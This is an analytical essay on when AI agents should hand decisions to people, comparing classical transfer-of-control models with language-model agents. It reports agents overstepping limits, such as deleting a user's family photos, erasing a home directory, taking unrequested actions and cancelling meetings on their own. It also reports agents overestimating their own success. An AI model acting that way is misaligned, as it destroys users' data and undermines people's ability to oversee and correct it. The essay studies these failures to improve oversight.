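# Do classical transfer-of-control models fit language-model agents?

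## Two kinds of agent and the decision to hand over control

Adjustable autonomy is a design in which control over decisions can shift between a software agent and a person during a task. Researchers developed mathematical models of it around 2000 for office programs that rescheduled meetings and found speakers for them. Agents built from large language models now face the same problem of when to hand over control on people's own computers, and it is not obvious that the older models fit them.

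Suppose a small team asks an agent to tidy a shared folder. The agent sorts the drafts, removes duplicates and comes to a subfolder of old exports that nobody has opened for two years. Deleting them from the terminal would bypass the trash, so the files would be gone for good. The agent can delete them anyway, or ask someone on the team and stop until an answer comes. It can postpone the decision while it tidies the rest of the folder, in case it finds a note about where the exports came from. It can also leave the subfolder alone and mention it at the end, or move the files to a holding area for a month. Moving the files is a delay action, a step that has some downside but gives the agent more time to reach a better decision.

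Similar cases have happened. In February 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an agent made by Anthropic, to organise his wife's desktop and let it delete temporary office files. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, the agent used the terminal to delete a folder with 15 years of family photos, and Davidov recovered them only because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. (The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* lists the deletion as alleged.) In July the investor Matt Shumer reported a larger loss, in which an agent running OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol erased most of his home directory during a clean-up (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1671*). Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI as saying that such deletions usually happened when the agent had full access and no sandbox (a restricted area for running commands), and the model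 tried to point the system's "home" variable at a temporary directory but deleted the home directory instead.

In both accounts, a slip in a command caused the loss, and no human or machine seems to have weighed the deletion and chosen it. This matters because an agent can begin to calculate when to ask only once it registers that it is about to do something worth asking about.

Having the agent ask about every action doesn't solve the problem, because almost all of the person's attention would go to steps that someone could later undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents, used a model to classify nearly a million agent actions, and only 0.8% of them appeared irreversible.

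### Handing over control

When the agent asks the team about the old exports, it transfers control of that one decision to them. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) treats whether and when to transfer control as the central problem of adjustable autonomy. A person often decides better than the agent, but asking interrupts their work, and they may be away or never see the message.

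According to Scerri and colleagues, earlier systems each relied on a single test for handing over control. Some handed over when the expected gain from doing so was positive, some when the agent was very uncertain, and others when a mistake could do serious harm or when the agent lacked the ability to decide. The agent then committed to either acting alone or waiting for the person, however long that took. Scerri and colleagues instead proposed a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handing over control, waiting, postponing the deadline and taking control back. For the folder, one strategy would be to ask the team, wait a day, move the exports to a holding area, ask again, and decide alone if no one has answered after a month.

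Comparing strategies requires their expected value, which is the average worth of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If deleting the exports has a 0.98 probability of removing some clutter, worth 1, and a 0.02 probability of destroying something worth 200, its expected value is 0.98 − 4, or about −3. Leaving the files alone is worth 0, so it is the better choice.

Decision quality is the expected value of a decision if a given party makes it, so it depends on how often that party errs and how much harm the errors do. The calculation also needs a response probability, which is the chance that a person who receives a question answers it by a given time, and a wait cost, which is what the team loses until someone makes the decision.

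The early agents that did this arithmetic were hand-built programs. The best-documented is the Electric Elves office assistant at the University of Southern California, which could ask its user about a meeting, wait, delay the meeting by one of several intervals, cancel it, or announce whether the user would attend. Its designers supplied the numbers, such as an estimate that a user took five minutes on average to answer a dialog box at a workstation and an hour to answer a message on a handheld device. A standard algorithm used these numbers to compute a policy, in effect a table with one action for each of 2,800 possible situations. If the program asked at a bad moment, a designer could look up the table entry and trace it to the numbers that produced it.

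### How a language-model agent works

A language-model agent has no such table. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes coding agents, a common kind, as systems that use a language model to read files, write and run code, and use command-line tools. It helps to separate the model from the software around it.

The model is a network with billions of numerical weights learned in training. It takes in a sequence of tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text) and produces more tokens. By itself it cannot open a folder, and it retains nothing from one call to the next.

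The harness is the ordinary software that does the rest. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model returns either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing a folder's contents. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls. The cycle ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. That message may report that the folder is tidy or ask the user a question, so asking a person is mechanically just another text output.

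Little of this is conventional program logic. In Ark, a small agent that Valente (2026) built for research and teaching and describes in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, the central loop takes 18 lines of code, while the system prompt, the standing instructions in plain English, takes 33. One of those 33 lines is an instruction not to edit a file that the model has not read. Valente added it after noticing that the model sometimes proposed changes to files it had never opened. The instruction makes this behaviour less likely but does not block it.

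Ark offers the model five narrow actions, such as reading a file or running the tests. Codex also offers a shell tool, which accepts any command the computer can run. This one tool therefore covers both looking into the subfolder and erasing it.

The harness can step in between the model's request and its execution. One way is a permission prompt, which requires a person to approve an action before it runs. The default settings in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long required the user to approve each action. Anthropic changed this in August 2026 for new sessions on most individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A classifier now checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to permission prompts.

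Claude Code also stops on its own initiative, separately from these checks. Anthropic found that it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Claude sorted the reasons, and Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

Whether the model asks about the old exports depends on learned behaviour. This comes from weights that training adjusted until the model's outputs scored well, not from code written for that decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how learned behaviour and written rules are combined. OpenAI trains the model to follow a policy on when to seek confirmation during computer use, and supplies the policy as text in the system message. Anyone with access to that message can read the policy, but the text doesn't show how the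 model will apply it to a particular folder. With earlier models, OpenAI also added cautious instructions to the prompt so that they would not overwrite users' data. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without such instructions, so the rule is no longer visible in the prompt.

The agent is also opaque in that no component holds a readable estimate of decision quality, such as the probability that a given deletion is a mistake, or a readable rule for weighing that estimate against the drawbacks of asking. One can tell the model to write down a probability, but the result is more output text, and its accuracy has to be tested by experiment.

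The model's internal activations may still contain the information. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier that converts those activations into a confidence estimate. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that probes recovered a well-calibrated signal from a forecasting model whose stated probabilities distorted it. But a probe has to be trained, and *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) points out that the training data must include cases the model gets wrong. For agents, *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) averages the model's internal states over the actions of a run, fits a classifier to past successes and failures, and then fits a curve that turns the classifier's score into a probability. So a designer who wants a number for decision quality has to construct it from records of past runs, and can use this method only with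 access to the model's internals.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score obtained in any of these ways can be good in one respect and bad in another. Calibration means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies of success, so about 70% of tasks that receive a score of 0.7 should succeed. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines perfect calibration as Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C, where C is the confidence and Z is the result, 1 if correct and 0 if not.

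Discrimination is how well a score ranks successes above failures, regardless of the scores' absolute values. The usual measure is AUROC, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

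Take ten tasks, of which the agent completes seven, and three invented scores for them (ties count as half in the AUROC):

| Score | Probabilities assigned | Calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.70 to all ten tasks | Exact: seven of ten succeed | 0.50 |
| Inflated | 0.99 to the seven successes, 0.90 to the three failures | Poor: no task at 0.90 succeeds | 1.00 |
| Mixed | 0.80 to five tasks, of which four succeed; 0.60 to five, of which three succeed | Exact at both levels | 0.62 |

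The flat score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing which tasks to hand over, because it is the same for all ten. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a model can appear well calibrated in this way, by predicting its average accuracy for every example. The inflated score sorts the tasks without error, but an agent that acts alone whenever its score is above 0.85 would do so on all ten. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found a similar combination of strong discrimination and poor calibration in several open models.

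Poor calibration is the easier defect to fix. With enough past runs, a designer can fit a curve that converts 0.99 and 0.90 into realistic probabilities without changing the ranking. Rescaling cannot fix the flat score, because it has no ranking. The mixed score is weak but usable as it is. Weak scores also occur in practice. A probe in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reached at best 0.59 when separating correct from incorrect answers.

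### What the classical calculation takes for granted

There is current interest in applying the older work to the newer agents. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that transfer-of-control strategies could govern when a modern agent acts, requests information, seeks authorisation or returns control, provided that their models can handle uncertain tool outcomes, reversibility, permissions and the availability of people. That is a demanding proviso. The calculation, as Scerri and colleagues set it up, rests on five assumptions:

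1. Someone knows the decision quality of each party. Scerri and colleagues promise the best strategy only if the designer has "correct models" of how well the agent and the person decide. For the shared folder, this means a trustworthy figure for the chance that the agent is right about the exports, and another for the team.

2. A model of the person exists and is accurate. It has to predict when an answer will come and how good the answer will be. The office assistant's designers assumed that any answer a user gave was correct.

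3. The possible actions and their costs fit on a list. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) recalls an earlier principle of Eric Horvitz, that an agent should weigh the expected cost of acting against that of deferring to the user, and notes that general-purpose language-model agents have a broader range of actions that is harder to anticipate.

4. The agent carries out the rule that the calculation yields. A hand-built program looks up its situation in the policy and does what the entry specifies. A language model may state a low chance of success and request the deletion in its next output, and unless the harness intervenes, the deletion runs.

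5. Agent and person pursue the same goal. Scerri and colleagues define the problem for a team whose members all work cooperatively on a joint activity, and the value to be maximised is the team's. With a learned agent this needs evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than its predecessor to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, including by taking actions that nobody had requested, though the absolute rates were low.

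## How the classical model chooses between acting, asking and waiting

One of the single-test rules that preceded transfer-of-control strategies already weighed probabilities against costs, and the later model extends its arithmetic.

### Choosing once

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that looked for meetings in each email a user opened and offered to add them to the calendar. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, estimated the probability p that the user wanted this help. LookOut could then open the calendar with an appointment filled in, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

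Each option has one value if the user wants help and another if not, and its expected value averages the two. For acting, with G for the goal of scheduling something, it is

EU(act) = p × u(act, G) + (1 − p) × u(act, not G)

Suppose acting is worth 1 to a user who wants help and 0 to one who doesn't, doing nothing is worth the reverse, and asking is worth 0.75 to either because a question is a small nuisance. If p is the probability that the user wants help, the expected value is p for acting, 1 − p for doing nothing, and 0.75 for asking. LookOut should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.25, act when it is above 0.75, and ask in between. These thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm to someone busy with other work, so the threshold for acting is higher. The designers supplied default utilities, and users could replace them or set the two thresholds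 themselves.

In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, first published in 1999, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013) applied similar reasoning to interruptions. They multiplied the rate at which a message loses value by the time until the user would have read it, then subtracted the expected harm of interrupting, averaged over what the user might be doing. If an email loses 0.2 units of value a minute and the user will next check in 30 minutes, an immediate alert saves 6 units. The program should send the alert if the expected harm of interrupting is less than 6 units.

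This work already counted delay as a loss, but its calculation assumes that the user takes in an alert when it arrives. LookOut did put a time limit on its questions. If the user didn't answer in time, its animated assistant made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That is reasonable when the user can still enter the appointment by hand, but it is a poor response when six people are waiting in a meeting room.

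Other rules used less information. As Scerri and colleagues describe it, Gunderson and Martin's rule for maintenance robots relied on uncertainty alone. An agent that followed it would interrupt someone to choose between two equally good meeting rooms, because the rule has no term for how much the choice matters. Dorais and colleagues, working on systems for Mars missions, had the agent hand over control when a wrong decision could do significant harm. That rule accounts for the stakes, but not for how likely the mistake is or whether the person would do any better.

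### A controller learned from examples

The first Electric Elves assistant learned from its user's choices instead of using utilities or an explicit rule. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes an early version, which proposed a repair, such as a five-minute delay, when a user seemed likely to be late for a meeting. A dialog box let the user choose a different repair and say whether the assistant should ask for confirmation in similar situations.

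C4.5, a standard program, used these answers to build two decision trees, which are branching sequences of questions about a case. One tree used eleven attributes, such as the meeting's time and the number of attendees, to predict which repair the user would choose. The other used twelve to predict whether the user would want the assistant to check first.

Five people tried the system for two weeks. Scerri and colleagues report results for two of them, based on 20 and 10 data points. One user's assistant stopped making errors after ten meetings, and that user let it act alone. The other user tended to choose a different repair each time. That user's assistant kept making errors and was given no autonomy. The results were promising, but 30 cases provide little evidence about rare and serious mistakes.

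Problems soon appeared. When the second tree called for a question, the assistant waited indefinitely for the answer, while other attendees sat in the meeting room with no news. The developers therefore added a limit of five minutes, after which the assistant acted alone. Performance improved, but once the system ran around the clock, Scerri and colleagues recorded some dramatic failures:

- One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from its training examples.
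- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- A third delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its learned rule correctly.
- A fourth volunteered Tambe for a presentation that he was unwilling to give. It had over-generalised from a few examples, and the time limit then forced a decision.

The five-minute limit looks worse given the designers' later estimates of reply times. If replies arrive at a constant rate and take five minutes on average, as the designers assumed for a user at a workstation, 37% of questions are still unanswered after five minutes. If they take an hour on average, as assumed for a handheld device, 92% are. So the limit would often have returned control to the assistant when the tree had predicted that the user should decide.

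The trees also did not account for how serious a mistake would be. They predicted what the user would choose or permit, but did not represent that cancelling the director's meeting was far worse than delaying it. They also did not account for later consequences. Each five-minute delay was minor, but 50 of them added up to more than four hours, and one longer delay would have annoyed everyone less. Scerri and colleagues accept that the trees might eventually have learned all this, but only from a very large amount of training data.

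### The expected value of a strategy

The model that replaced the trees uses four quantities to assign a value to a whole sequence of steps, including what happens if nobody answers.

- EQ(t) is a given party's decision quality at time t. It can change as information arrives. Shortly before a meeting, for example, users know better whether they will be on time.
- P(t) describes when an answer is likely to come. It is a probability density, so the area under it from 0 to t is the response probability.
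- W(t) is the total wait cost if the decision remains unmade until time t. It never falls, and it stops rising at a deadline, when all the harm from delay has happened.
- A delay action has a value D, the number of minutes by which it sets back the clock for wait costs, and a price K, which the team pays at once.

Scerri and colleagues write strategies as strings of letters. A means the agent decides, e means another party (here, the person) has control, and D means the agent takes a delay action. The failed time limit was e(5)A, which gives the person control for five minutes before the agent decides.

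An answer at time t is worth its quality minus the wait cost up to then. The value of a strategy is the average of this over all the times at which an answer might come. Let T be the time at which the agent takes back control, N(T) the probability that no answer has come by then, and s the time of the delay action. Then

EU(A) = EQₐ(0) − W(0)

EU(e) = ∫₀^∞ P(t) × [EQₑ(t) − W(t)] dt

EU(eA) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [EQₑ(t) − W(t)] dt + N(T) × [EQₐ(T) − W(T)]

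EU(eDeA) = ∫₀ˢ P(t) × [EQₑ(t) − W(t)] dt + ∫ₛᵀ P(t) × [EQₑ(t) − C(t) − K] dt + N(T) × [EQₐ(T) − C(T) − K]

In the first line, the agent decides immediately, which the model treats as taking no time. In the second, the person keeps control until they answer, however long that takes. The third has one term for an answer that arrives before T and another for no answer by then, in which case the agent decides itself and the team is also worse off for having waited. The fourth splits the period before T into the time before the delay action and the time after it.

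After a delay action, the total wait cost is

C(t) = W(s) + W(t − D) − W(s − D)

The team has already incurred W(s). From then on it adds only the increase along the earlier part of the cost curve, from s − D to t − D. Scerri and colleagues' full equation for eDeA matches the total above, but the formula in their running text reverses the signs of the last two terms.

An example with a meeting shows which version is right. Suppose the team loses nothing by waiting until the meeting is due to start, and 0.5 a minute after that. Ten minutes after the start, when the team has lost 5, the agent postpones the meeting by 15 minutes, so the new start is five minutes away. If the answer comes ten minutes later, the team loses nothing for the first five minutes and 2.5 for the next five. The total is 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, compared with 10 if the agent had not postponed. The formula in the running text gives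 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, which is wrong because the total would fall as the wait continued, and the team would gain from a late answer.

### A worked example

Suppose the agent tidying the shared folder has reached the old exports, and a colleague cannot start work until someone decides what to do with them. A right decision is worth 10 and a wrong one −10. The person who knows the files is always right, so their decision quality is 10. The agent is right 80% of the time, so its decision quality is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Each minute of waiting subtracts 0.5 from the value of the decision, and the person takes five minutes to reply on average.

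If the agent acts at once, the expected value is 6. If it asks and waits, the expected value is 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, so it should ask.

The same answer follows from looking one moment ahead. Suppose that replies arrive at a constant rate r, so that a person who has been silent for 20 minutes is as likely to answer in the next minute as at the start. Scerri and colleagues make this assumption for individual decisions about meetings. With a mean reply time of five minutes, r is 0.2 a minute. An answer improves the decision by 10 − 6 = 4, so a minute of waiting brings an expected gain of about 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and costs 0.5. In general, with a steady wait cost c, the agent should ask when

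r × (10 − 6) > c

If the person is out of the office and takes an average of 60 minutes to reply, the expected gain from waiting falls to about 0.07 a minute, while waiting still loses 0.5 a minute. Asking and waiting is worth 10 − 30 = −20, so the agent should act. The break-even point is a mean reply time of eight minutes. Only the reply time differs between the two cases, not the quality of either party's decision, so a rule based only on uncertainty or possible harm would treat them alike.

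### When to take control back

Scerri and colleagues state in Lemma 1 that a strategy should end with the agent in control if, at some moment before the deadline, the expected loss from waiting any longer exceeds the difference between the person's decision quality and the agent's.

In the worked example that moment never comes. However long the agent has already waited, the expected further wait is five minutes, which costs 2.5, and the person's decision is still better by 4. A time limit can only do harm. If the agent takes control back after T minutes,

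EU(eA) = 6 + 1.5 × [1 − exp(−T/5)]

This is 6.9 for a five-minute limit and 7.3 for a ten-minute limit, and it approaches 7.5 as the limit grows. Scerri and colleagues likewise conclude that, in general, if wait costs do not accelerate and the reply rate stays constant, an agent that was right to hand over control should leave it with the person indefinitely, even if the total wait cost becomes high.

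A time limit is useful when one of those conditions fails. Each extra minute of delay may do more harm than the last, as when a room full of people becomes steadily more impatient. Or silence may be informative. Suppose the agent believes there is an 80% chance that the person is at their desk, with a mean reply time of five minutes, and a 20% chance that they are out, with a mean of 60. Each silent minute makes it more likely that they are out. After about five and a half minutes, the expected gain from another minute falls below 0.5, and the agent should decide for itself. This strategy is worth 6.3, compared with 6 for acting at once and 2 for waiting indefinitely.

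That is close to the five-minute limit that failed in the office, which suggests that the length of the limit was not the main problem. The outcome when the limit runs out depends on the agent's decision quality. In the earlier example of a person who is certainly at their desk, the five-minute limit lowers the value of asking from 7.5 to −2.6 if the agent's own decision is worth −20 because it might be a disastrous cancellation. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern with their own figures. In their results, e(5)A did well when the assistant's decision quality was close to the user's, and very badly when the user's was about ten times as high.

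### When to buy time

Under Lemma 2, a strategy should include a delay action if the expected saving in wait costs exceeds the cost of the delay. A delay saves wait costs when it moves the team to a flatter part of the cost curve. If costs continued at 0.5 a minute after the delay, C(t) would equal W(t) and the delay would save nothing.

In the shared folder, the agent could move the exports to a holding area. Suppose this lets the colleague work undisturbed for an hour, after which each minute the question stays open again lowers a strategy's value by 0.5. The table compares the best strategies with and without this step. The last column gives the difference in value, which is the largest loss the move could cause and still be worthwhile.

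| Mean reply time | Best value without the delay | Value with a free hour | Highest worthwhile price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9.5 (ask) | 10.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 minutes | 7.5 (ask) | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| 8 minutes | 6.0 (ask or act) | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 minutes | 6.0 (act) | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 600 minutes | 6.0 (act) | 6.4 | 0.4 |

The extra hour is worth most when the person's reply time is neither very short nor very long. It is almost pointless if the person replies within a minute, or if they take ten hours, since the hour will then probably pass without a reply. Scerri and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they plotted the value of a delay action with exponentially rising wait costs. In the row for 60 minutes, asking is worthwhile only if the agent can also use the delay, which a model limited to acting and asking would miss.

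When one delay helps, a second may or may not help further. Lemma 3 states that any number of delay actions is optimal for some combination of qualities, reply times and wait costs, so a designer cannot fix the best number in advance for every application. In practice, several things limit the number. When wait costs accelerate, the first delay moves the team to a part of the curve where costs rise more slowly, so the next delay saves less. Attendees also find the third postponement of a meeting more annoying than the first. The office assistant's cost function assigned an infinite cost to a fourth postponement, which ruled out any repeat of the meeting that was moved almost 50 times.

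The lemmas imply that no strategy is best in every situation, and that a longer strategy is not always better than a single handover. To test how often longer strategies are better, Scerri and colleagues generated random teams of 3 to 25 decision-makers, with random reply rates and decision qualities. One member of each team could always decide instantly, but less well than the rest. In 70% of cases, the optimal strategy transferred control more than once. When wait costs grew very slowly, the best strategy was usually to hand over to the best decision-maker and wait. When they grew fast, it was usually to give that decision-maker a short time to respond and then take control back. Strategies with several transfers and delays were optimal mostly at intermediate growth rates. The experiment assumed that wait costs rise exponentially, so the 70% figure depends on that assumption.

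### What the model recommended for meetings

Scerri and colleagues then calculated expected values for the office assistant's main task, deciding what to tell the other attendees when a user might be late. They compared a small meeting with the user as an active participant to a large one with the user as a passive participant. The last column shows what the deployed assistant did. Its policy came from a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a series of actions under uncertainty.

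| Meeting and user's location | A: act | e: ask and wait | eA: ask, then act | eDA: ask, delay, then act | Deployed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDeDA |
| Small, away from department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDeA |
| Small, at meeting location | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | eA |
| Large, in office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDeA |
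| Large, away from department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDeA |
| Large, at meeting location | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | eA |

Asking and waiting indefinitely was the best choice in the folder example, but it does extremely badly in every row here because the wait cost rises exponentially. When that cost rises faster than the chance of continued silence falls, the longest waits dominate the average and produce enormous negative values. The figure of −2 × 10¹⁷ is not a realistic measure of the harm of keeping people waiting in a lecture room. The ranking of the choices is more informative than the size of the numbers, and it suggests that when wait costs accelerate, an agent that asks a question needs a fallback in case no answer comes.

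Asking with a fallback more than doubles the value of acting alone in four of the six rows. But for the large meeting with the user away from the department, acting alone and asking first are both worth 14.6, so asking adds nothing, and a delay after asking cuts the value to 7.7. In the other rows, the gap between eA and eDA is often tiny. For the small meeting with the user in the office it is 0.15, which is too small to matter given how rough the inputs were.

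The deployed policy often delayed once or twice before asking, to gain time and reduce its uncertainty. The simpler model doesn't capture these opening delays. Apart from them, the policy in each row follows the strategy with the highest calculated value, or one tied for highest. This is good evidence that the assistant implemented the model, but it doesn't independently confirm that the model was right about meetings, because both calculations used the designers' estimates.

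Daily use provides some evidence of that kind. Ten people relied on the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. After the new model replaced the decision trees, none of the four failures recurred. The remaining mistakes were typically questions asked a few minutes earlier than necessary. This before-and-after comparison covered one research group, which included the system's designers, and it cannot show how much each part of the model contributed to the improvement. Users also adapted to the assistants, and some preferred to arrive a minute or two early in case their assistant decided they were late and delayed the meeting. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on the project, lists privacy and social norms among its main lessons, alongside adjustable autonomy.

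The full planner was not always necessary. When choosing a speaker for research meetings, the costs and the pattern of incoming offers changed little from week to week, so under the model one fixed strategy should be enough. Scerri and colleagues replaced the planner for this task with three lines of code that implemented eA, and checked the code against logs of three past selections. The planner had closed bidding with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left, and the code would have closed it with 26%, 20% and 23% left.

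Scerri and colleagues also tested the model on robots. Goodrich and colleagues had measured how well teams of robots performed under four control schemes as their operator neglected them for longer. Scerri and colleagues expressed each scheme as a strategy, with direct remote control as e and full autonomy as A, and obtained curves of the same general shape as the measured ones. They already knew the measured results when they chose the strategies and the relative decision qualities, so this is a weaker test than a prediction made in advance.

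### Where the numbers came from

The office assistant calculated its decision quality from predictions about the user and never assessed how reliable its own reasoning was. If it was considering a 15-minute delay, for instance, the planner combined the probability that the user would arrive 15 minutes late with the benefit of the delay in that case, the probability that the user would arrive on time with the harm in that case, and so on for the other possibilities. The probabilities came from the user's current location and the designers' model of how people moved around the building. The designers also chose the values of the outcomes.

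This worked because the decision was narrow. A user either doesn't attend or arrives some number of minutes past the hour, so a designer can list the ways an announcement might be wrong and assign a penalty to each.

The strategy is guaranteed to be the best one only if such figures are correct. Scerri and colleagues tested how much errors in some of them would matter by changing one weight at a time and counting the situations in which the policy selected each action. Small changes around the deployed settings made little difference, but in other ranges the policy changed sharply, especially when they varied the value of holding the meeting without the user.

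As the penalty for postponing a meeting increased, the number of situations in which the assistant asked rose at first and then fell. It could postpone without asking when the penalty was small, because a mistake did little harm, and it could safely rule out postponing when the penalty was very large. As the expected reply time increased, the assistant went from asking often to asking rarely over a fairly narrow range, and it never asked when the expected delay was long enough.

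The folder example shows the effect of misjudging decision quality. Asking is worth 7.5, so the agent should act alone only if it is right more than 87.5% of the time. Suppose a designer assumes the agent is right 90% of the time. Its decision quality then appears to be 8, and it acts without asking. If it is really right 80% of the time, each decision loses 1.5 compared with asking. If it is right half the time, the loss is 7.5. The calculation gives the same output in all three cases, so the designer can't tell from it that the 90% was wrong.

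Scerri and colleagues recognised that the people involved might know their own abilities better than the designer did, and let users forbid or require particular actions. They also considered having the agent learn the missing figures from experience, but warned that this could take arbitrarily many interactions.

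## Can a language-model agent judge its own chance of success?

The office assistant's designers supplied the figure for its decision quality, and the calculation could not reveal an error in it. Getting this figure seems easier with a language-model agent, because the harness can prompt the model to estimate how likely it is to be right.

If the agent overestimates its chance of being right, it stops asking for help when it should. In the folder example, the agent's decision is worth 6 and asking is worth 7.5. But if the agent puts its chance of being right at 95% instead of 80%, its decision appears to be worth 9, so it acts alone and loses 1.5 on average. Researchers have measured errors much larger than these 15 percentage points.

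### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues reported the most detailed test in February 2026, in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They gave 100 programming tasks to agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The tasks were a random sample from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent changes an existing code base and tests show whether it has succeeded. The average solution changes 107 lines across four files, and a run could take about 15 minutes.

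A second agent, running on the same model as the first, estimated the probability that the first would succeed. It could read and search the code but could not run it. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the first agent's steps, it saw the run so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the set of changes). In one variant of this review, it was instructed to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

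| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

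Every average prediction is at least 20 points too high. The errors also strongly favour acting alone: 62% of the estimates for failed runs gave a chance of success of 70% or more, while only 11% of those for successful runs gave one below 30%.

The AUROC figures are close to the 0.5 expected from random ranking. They are also imprecise because there were only 100 tasks. The 95% interval for GPT's estimates before the work runs from 0.50 to 0.75. Still, for all three models, the estimate made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary review of the finished patch, even though the review had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. For example, when an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the first estimate was 45% because the agent might not find the exact name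 of an internal option. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

Confidence tended to fall during a run. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, which is below its actual success rate. Average confidence in successful runs stayed within five points of that in failed runs, and Claude's fell slightly further in the runs that succeeded, so a harness that called a person whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted good runs about as often as bad ones. Gemini was a partial exception because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, although it still predicted success 80% of the time on average.

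Looking for bugs made the estimates less overconfident. One patch for a library catalogue added a missing identifier to a list of fields. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would still drop the identifier, and gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch did fail. The extra scrutiny raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52, a small increase compared with the cost of most people's time.

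### Repairing the level and repairing the ranking

For GPT, the bug hunt lowered the estimates by 11 points on tasks that had succeeded and by 12 points on tasks that had failed. A designer could get the same effect by subtracting a constant, and a better one by fitting a curve to past outcomes. When Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve to the ordinary reviews, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency fell from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas the bug hunt reduced it to 0.30. But the curve preserves the order of the estimates, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Most of the corrected estimates must therefore be close to 35%, whether or not the patch works.

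The bug hunt seems to have helped the other two models somewhat in telling failures from successes. It lowered Gemini's estimates by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. For both models, the difference between the two drops is not statistically significant in a sample of this size.

The folder example shows what each repair is worth. If recalibration tells the agent that it is right 80% of the time, it asks about every subfolder of this kind and earns 7.5 instead of 6. A perfect ranking would let it act alone on the 80% of decisions that it gets right and ask about the rest:

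0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 9.5

Correcting the level therefore gains 1.5, and a perfect ranking would gain another 2. A weak ranking gains much less. Suppose a score sorts the decisions into two equal groups, and the agent is right 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. This score has an AUROC of 0.66, higher than any in the table above. The agent acts alone in the first group, where its decisions are worth 8 on average, and asks in the second, where asking is worth 7.5. The overall average is 7.75, only 0.25 better than always asking.

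*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), however, judged agents' stated confidence useful for ranking. It tested three ways of prompting agents to state their confidence, and all three produced scores too high to read as probabilities without recalibration.

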